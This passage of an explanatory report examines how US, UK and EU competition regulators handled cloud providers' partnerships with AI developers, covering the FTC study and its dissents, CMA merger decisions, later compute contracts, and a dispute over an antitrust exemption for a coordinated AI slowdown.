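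The last concern was providers' access to their partners' sensitive information. All three providers build AI models that may compete with their partners' models. A provider that sees which products are selling, or how a partner trains its models, could copy the most successful work. Developers might then invest less in new ideas, because they would expect to share the rewards. Providers also run marketplaces for other developers' models. At least one made business decisions using data on how often customers chose its own models over outside ones.

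Some of this sharing is necessary. A provider can't plan data centres without knowing how much compute its biggest customers will want, and one provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for that purpose. To show harm, an investigator would have to trace confidential data from the people who manage the partnership to those who design or price a competing product, and then show that the product changed as a result. In a blog post published with the report, FTC staff listed open questions, including how providers share information between their cloud, investment and AI teams.

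### Ferguson's and Holyoak's objections

In their report, FTC staff did not find that anyone broke the law. They took evidence only from the five companies, not from rival developers, rival cloud providers or customers. They also did not define a market by working out which products customers treat as substitutes, a step needed to determine how much market power a company has. They wrote that judging the partnerships' effect on competition was beyond the report's scope.

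The commissioners voted 5-0 to release the report, but two objected to its chapter on areas to watch. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, Ferguson welcomed the description of the deals and the insights from company documents. He shared the underlying worry, writing that the FTC must make sure large technology companies do not control AI innovators to blunt a competitive threat. But he thought a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry's future, and he told readers to skip the chapter or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

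Ferguson's evidence was largely the staff's own hedging, so he disagreed with them about whether a regulator should publish possibilities it hasn't tested, but hardly about what the study had proved. The report meets part of his objection by warning readers not to apply its analysis to other partnerships. His criticism still holds in one respect, because the report doesn't say how likely any of the harms were. But anyone who followed his advice to skip the chapter would miss new facts, including the complaint about hoarding and the provider's admission that it could not serve start-ups. The FTC could have answered most of his objection by moving those passages into the chapter on contract terms.

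Lina Khan was less guarded in the FTC's press release, saying the report shed light on how partnerships "can create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs". Staff had evidence of how this might happen, but had not shown that any start-up lost compute because of a partnership.

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) said the report left no doubt that the three providers played significant roles in shaping AI markets. She shared Ferguson's objections and also suggested future study of whether contracts between these companies contain terms that lead to limits on free speech in consumer products. The report does not address this, although staff could have looked for such terms because the FTC had ordered the companies to produce all their partnership agreements.

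The law firm Squire Patton Boggs argued that the report's qualifications made it less useful as a basis for enforcement. A lawsuit would need more evidence. But staff now knew what kinds of records the companies kept, which would help them write narrower demands in a later investigation.

### How the partnerships changed

The partnerships have become less exclusive since the companies stopped supplying information to the FTC. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon, which said it would invest $50 billion. In April OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly revised their agreement so that OpenAI could offer its models and products on other platforms. Microsoft has invested in Anthropic, so Microsoft and Amazon now each have money in both rival developers. A developer with several suppliers can bargain harder, but an investor with stakes in both developers may have less reason to want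 them to undercut each other.

Microsoft has also become more of a competitor to OpenAI. Their revised agreement leaves Microsoft free to compete directly, according to *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026), and Microsoft released seven models of its own in June 2026. If it still receives confidential information from OpenAI, the FTC staff's third concern has become more pressing.

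The spending commitments have grown. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI reached $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, about twice what it had invested in OpenAI since 2019. In the following quarter that revenue was $10 billion, or about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to the company filing cited in Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). Microsoft's investment can't account for all this money, so a new study of circular spending would have to include OpenAI's customers and other investors.

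More is public about Anthropic because it had to disclose its finances and contracts before selling shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, says its non-voting shares belong mainly to "strategic business partners". A company owned by its seven co-founders was to hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust would choose most of the board. The providers therefore still lacked voting power, even as their investments and contracts grew much larger.

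*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reported that the amended filing commits Anthropic to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110.0 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the compute. Payments are due as the providers deliver the capacity. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported that the Amazon commitment runs until April 2036. Spread evenly over a decade, that commitment is about $11 billion a year, compared with $0.8 billion a year under the 2023 contract.

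Using three suppliers makes Anthropic less dependent on any one of them, but the minimums create a switching cost. Moving work to a fourth provider saves Anthropic nothing until it has used the compute it must pay for, so the new provider is competing with capacity that is in effect free. The minimums matter much less if Anthropic needs more compute than they cover. AIStockWire reported that Anthropic can also end each contract if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's own customers have no such spending commitment and can leave at any time. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. These could eventually reduce its dependence on the cloud providers.

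FTC staff had to infer the link between investment and compute from internal papers, but it now appears in published contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, while Amazon's further funding depends on computing capacity. Amazon has capped its stake at 12%. Anthropic's IPO filing also bears on the staff's concern about customer data, because the providers that run cloud marketplaces can see a growing share of Anthropic's business. EconoTimes reported that these marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

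Even in these contracts, Anthropic blacked out chip prices, Google's revenue targets and the capacity figures behind Amazon's funding. OpenAI has made no public filing of its own. FTC staff never said which partnership contained the parity clause, so outsiders can't tell whether it is still in force.

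## Whether competition law reached the partnerships and the cloud

The FTC's staff described the partnerships without judging whether they were lawful. Merger control applies to such a deal only if the deal gives one company enough power over another and passes a test of size or market share.

In the UK, the CMA can review a deal only if the businesses come under common ownership or control. In the 2024 cases, either the target also needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK, with the deal adding to that share. The CMA normally has four months to act after a deal is completed or its main facts become known, whichever is later.

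The lowest level of control is material influence, the ability to affect a company's strategic direction and commercial aims without being able to dictate them. It can come from votes, board seats, or an agreement to supply or lend to a company that depends on the deal. The next level is de facto control, the power to determine the company's policy without a controlling stake. A move from one level to the next counts as a new merger.

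The EU's threshold is higher than the UK's. The Commission can review a deal only if the investor gains the possibility of lasting decisive influence, typically the power to impose or veto decisions on budgets, business plans or senior appointments. The CMA can therefore examine some cloud providers' deals that the Commission cannot.

| Deal | CMA decision | Enough influence or control? | Turnover or share test | Result |
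|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | 17 May 2024 | No | Not reached | Outside merger control |
| Microsoft–Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Yes | Share test met | Reviewed and cleared |
| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Undecided | Neither met | Outside merger control |
| Google–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No | Turnover test failed, share undecided | Outside merger control |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no increase to de facto control | Not reached | Outside merger control |

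### Mistral and Anthropic

The Mistral inquiry was the shortest, and it produced the test that the CMA used afterwards. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) argues that a contract for compute, or for selling models through a cloud provider's platform, could give the provider material influence if the developer came to depend on it. The CMA would look for exclusivity and for terms that restricted how the developer sold its technology.

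Microsoft had little influence over Mistral as either an investor or a commercial partner. Its €15 million of convertible bonds would have converted into less than 1% of Mistral's shares, with no board seat or special veto. Microsoft's Azure cloud service supplied a modest part of the compute Mistral had contracted for, and Mistral also sold its models through Amazon and others.

MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* said the dependency test was so vague that it cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer, which might deter investors. The CMA did not set a numerical threshold for dependence. But it closed the case less than a month after announcing it, and its reasons would reassure an investor with a small stake and a non-exclusive contract.

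Google's ties to Anthropic were closer. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google held convertible debt as well as its non-voting shares, and sold Anthropic's models on its platform. A side letter, first signed in October 2022, let Google consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. Outsiders counting partnerships from press releases would have missed these rights, and the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while looking into Amazon's deal.

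The CMA accepted that consultation rights could contribute to material influence, but in this case other investors had the same or similar rights and might want different things from Anthropic. Anthropic also bought compute from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and raised money from many investors. Internal documents showed a lot of contact with Google, but mostly about technical matters and carrying out the contracts. The CMA found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google in setting its commercial policy.

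The CMA ended its Amazon inquiry because the partnership was below the size thresholds for review. Like Google, Amazon had rights to consult and advise Anthropic's managers. PYMNTS's *UK's CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won't Lessen Competition in AI* reports that the CMA took comments from 24 April to 9 May 2024 and launched the formal inquiry on 8 August. Despite that headline, the CMA never decided whether the deal would lessen competition. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and that the companies did not have a 25% share on any reasonable measure of their sales. It therefore left open whether Amazon had material influence.

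A weakness of using turnover to decide which AI deals to review is that a developer may have few UK sales when a cloud provider gains influence over it, and many more a few years later. By then the deadline for reviewing the deal may have passed, and the CMA would need a new deal or an increase in control before it could act.

### Inflection

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, but did not buy the company. Inflection and its shareholders also gave up any legal claims over the hiring.

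In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA treated the arrangement as a merger. It reasoned that an AI product soon becomes obsolete without further development, so the development team and its know-how are the core of the business. Microsoft had taken over that team and could continue its plans. The CMA added that hiring a team with relevant know-how might count as a merger even without other assets, which would prevent companies from avoiding merger control by hiring only the team.

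The deal passed the share test because the CMA counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's for this purpose. ChatGPT, Microsoft's own chatbots and Inflection's chatbot Pi had a combined share of more than 25%, measured by UK web visits in February 2024. Pi contributed between 0 and 5 percentage points. Web visits are a poor measure of revenue or time spent on a phone app, but they were enough to bring the deal within the CMA's powers.

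The CMA could then examine harm to competition, and found little. Pi had a tiny share of visits and had struggled to keep its users. Rivals did not see its emotionally intelligent style as a serious threat, and could copy its features if customers came to value them. Potential business customers did not identify anything that made Inflection's model more attractive than those of established rivals. The CMA cleared the deal on 4 September 2024, about seven weeks after opening its first-phase investigation.

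The CMA's evidence included a "teach-in" at which Suleyman, by then a Microsoft executive, explained the industry, Inflection's work and the deal. Officials also questioned competitors, investors and customers, and said they had tested the evidence rigorously. An agency needs its own technical staff to test evidence well when some of it comes from an executive of the buyer.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

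The CMA opened its investigation of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI on 8 December 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. The CMA wanted to know whether Microsoft's part in his return showed that Microsoft now controlled OpenAI. If so, Microsoft might restrict access to OpenAI's models for its rivals in cloud computing or office software, where it was already strong.

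In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019, and Microsoft agreed. The CMA had not investigated at that time because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. It was now too late to review the 2019 deal. The CMA could act only if Microsoft's influence had since grown into de facto control, so it looked for evidence of this in Microsoft's investment, its supply of compute and its rights over OpenAI's technology.

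Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its formal rights were mostly the usual protections for an investor's money. Its earlier agreements had let it appoint a director to OpenAI's non-profit parent, but it never did. It had more influence in practice. Internal documents showed regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and cases where Microsoft had used its position as the main funder to exert "considerable influence". That position weakened in October 2024, when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors, including Microsoft, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with banks.

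The CMA judged that Microsoft influenced but did not drive the events of November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for reasons unconnected with the partnership and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Microsoft then hired Altman temporarily and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and the CMA accepted that he might not have returned without this support. But most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to resign. Microsoft was consulted about the new board only through Altman, and its role was not decisive.

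Compute gave Microsoft stronger leverage. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive compute supplier for years while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly. The CMA found that Microsoft's conduct, redacted in the published text, had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. In January 2025 the two companies loosened the arrangement. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on new capacity and remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, but OpenAI could build capacity elsewhere, mainly for research and training. The CMA thought Microsoft could still use compute to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI.

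Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with some exceptions, including artificial general intelligence, and some of OpenAI's commercial plans were restricted. In early 2023 OpenAI talked to Microsoft about collaborating with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI did make a deal with Apple, but Microsoft seems to have been content to allow it. The deal is therefore weaker evidence of OpenAI's independence than it looks, because it doesn't show what would have happened if Microsoft had objected.

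During the inquiry, OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. But in September 2024 it described ways Microsoft could influence five critical inputs, and gave examples of Microsoft doing so. OpenAI was planning a corporate restructuring and seeking more compute at the time, so it had its own reasons to draw attention to Microsoft's power. The CMA checked both accounts against internal documents.

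The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. OpenAI had found other investors, obtained compute elsewhere and launched products that competed with Microsoft's. The CMA acknowledged that no "bright line" separates material influence from the ability to determine a company's policy, and stressed that it had not found the partnership harmless.

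The timing matters because the CMA judged the partnership as it stood in March 2025. A year earlier, OpenAI still had an exclusive compute supplier and fewer sources of money. The law firm Macfarlanes noted that the inquiry took 15 months and said the companies may have changed some terms in response to it. If they did, the CMA achieved part of what a remedy might have, but OpenAI's need for more compute could explain the changes just as well.

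Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, signed the decisions on OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Mistral. None of the four decisions mentions the agency's technologists, so there is no public evidence of what they contributed.

### What the European Commission did

The Commission also considered whether it could review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported in May that the deal would escape a formal investigation because it fell short of a takeover. Vestager confirmed this in a speech on 28 June 2024, saying that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI on a lasting basis. She said the Commission would still ask the companies about exclusivity clauses, which it could pursue under the rules against anti-competitive agreements.

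The Inflection deal was too small for automatic EU review, so seven member states asked the Commission to take it on. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina, that national authorities cannot refer a deal to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves. The seven states withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the file even though it regarded the hiring as a merger.

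### Cases about market power and conduct

Regulators can act against a powerful company even if it isn't merging with another. The CMA began investigating the whole UK cloud market in October 2023. According to its OpenAI decision, by January 2025 it had provisionally found that Amazon and Microsoft were the largest suppliers, and that they and Google were strong in compute for AI. It had also found that access to foundation models was not yet a major reason for customers to choose one cloud over another. For the time being, that weakened the theory that Microsoft could use OpenAI's models to win cloud customers.

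The inquiry group concluded in its final report, on 31 July 2025, that competition in cloud services was not working well, partly because switching was difficult and Microsoft's software licences put rival clouds at a disadvantage. It recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft strategic market status. The CMA was due to decide early in 2026 whether to investigate. The recommendation placed no duties on either company, but strategic market status would allow the CMA to set rules of conduct for each and to use the testing powers that Hayter had described to the Lords committee.

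On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the DMA even though they did not meet its usual size thresholds. It aimed to finish both in about a year. A third investigation concerned whether the DMA's rules, written largely for consumer platforms, suit cloud computing.

The Commission has also examined how AI developers reach users. In December 2025 it opened a case under ordinary competition law into Meta's restrictions on rival AI providers' use of WhatsApp. In January 2026 it began setting out how Google must give rival AI services access to Android features and search data under the DMA. The Google case in particular calls for the engineering judgement that Davies described.

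In the United States, Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the FTC had opened a broad investigation of Microsoft covering its cloud business, software licensing and AI. The investigation continued after Khan's time as chair, and in February 2026 Bloomberg reported that the agency was questioning Microsoft's competitors. The FTC normally keeps investigations confidential and seldom names the staff behind a case, so outsiders can't tell how far its technologists are involved.

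### Why regulators challenged so few partnerships

The legal tests explain most of the UK results. Microsoft's stake in Mistral was tiny, and Anthropic had several suppliers and too little UK turnover. Weak evidence of harm explains only the Inflection decision, because the CMA did not assess harm in the other four cases.

Political influence is hardest to rule out in the OpenAI decision. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that critics suspected government pressure to favour growth had guided the outcome. In January 2025, six weeks before the decision, ministers had replaced Bokkerink as the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. TechRadar also noted that the decision came one day after the inquiry was launched. The CMA had spent more than a year collecting evidence before the formal launch, which its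 *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* dates to 4 March 2025, so the short gap is less suspicious than it sounds.

The other four decisions came before Gurr's appointment and were similarly permissive, which counts against politics as a general explanation. But the OpenAI decision depended on a fine judgement about degrees of control, and pressure could change the outcome of such a judgement without leaving evidence. The CMA's published reasons are coherent, but so much of the evidence is redacted that outsiders cannot check how close the decision was.

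### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

By September 2026, some AI developers were asking for permission to cooperate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom. The case for slowing down together is that a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. But US courts have long treated agreements between competitors to limit output as among the most serious antitrust offences, so Amodei sought an exemption.

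Ferguson responded on 15 September at Georgetown University. He said that if companies asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off". He reasoned that new rules could keep challengers out while the exemption let established companies cooperate (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Trump administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

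Ferguson's objection is about the companies' motives and the likely effect on market entry. It doesn't rebut Amodei's claim about the danger. Godoy reported that this danger included AI agents able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. Companies can have a commercial interest in a slowdown and still be right that one is needed. An exemption limited to specific risks, with government supervision and an end date, would address more of Ferguson's concern than a general exemption.

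OpenAI's chief executive backed the call to slow down and said his company would not wait for a waiver. Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement. The complaint relied on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Such statements show that executives favoured slowing down, but the plaintiffs must prove that the companies agreed with one another to do so.

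Others doubt that the companies need an exemption. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed their own structure for safety talks. Whether an exemption is needed depends largely on what the companies want to do together. Agreeing when to release a new model affects what customers can buy, but sharing a method for testing models doesn't have to.

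An agreement between AI companies on the pace of development would also complicate the merger decisions. The CMA took no action against the Google–Anthropic partnership partly because it found that Anthropic set its own commercial policy, and the timing of new models is a central part of that policy. A US antitrust exemption would not protect the companies everywhere they sell. Europe has no authority they could ask for an equivalent waiver, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.
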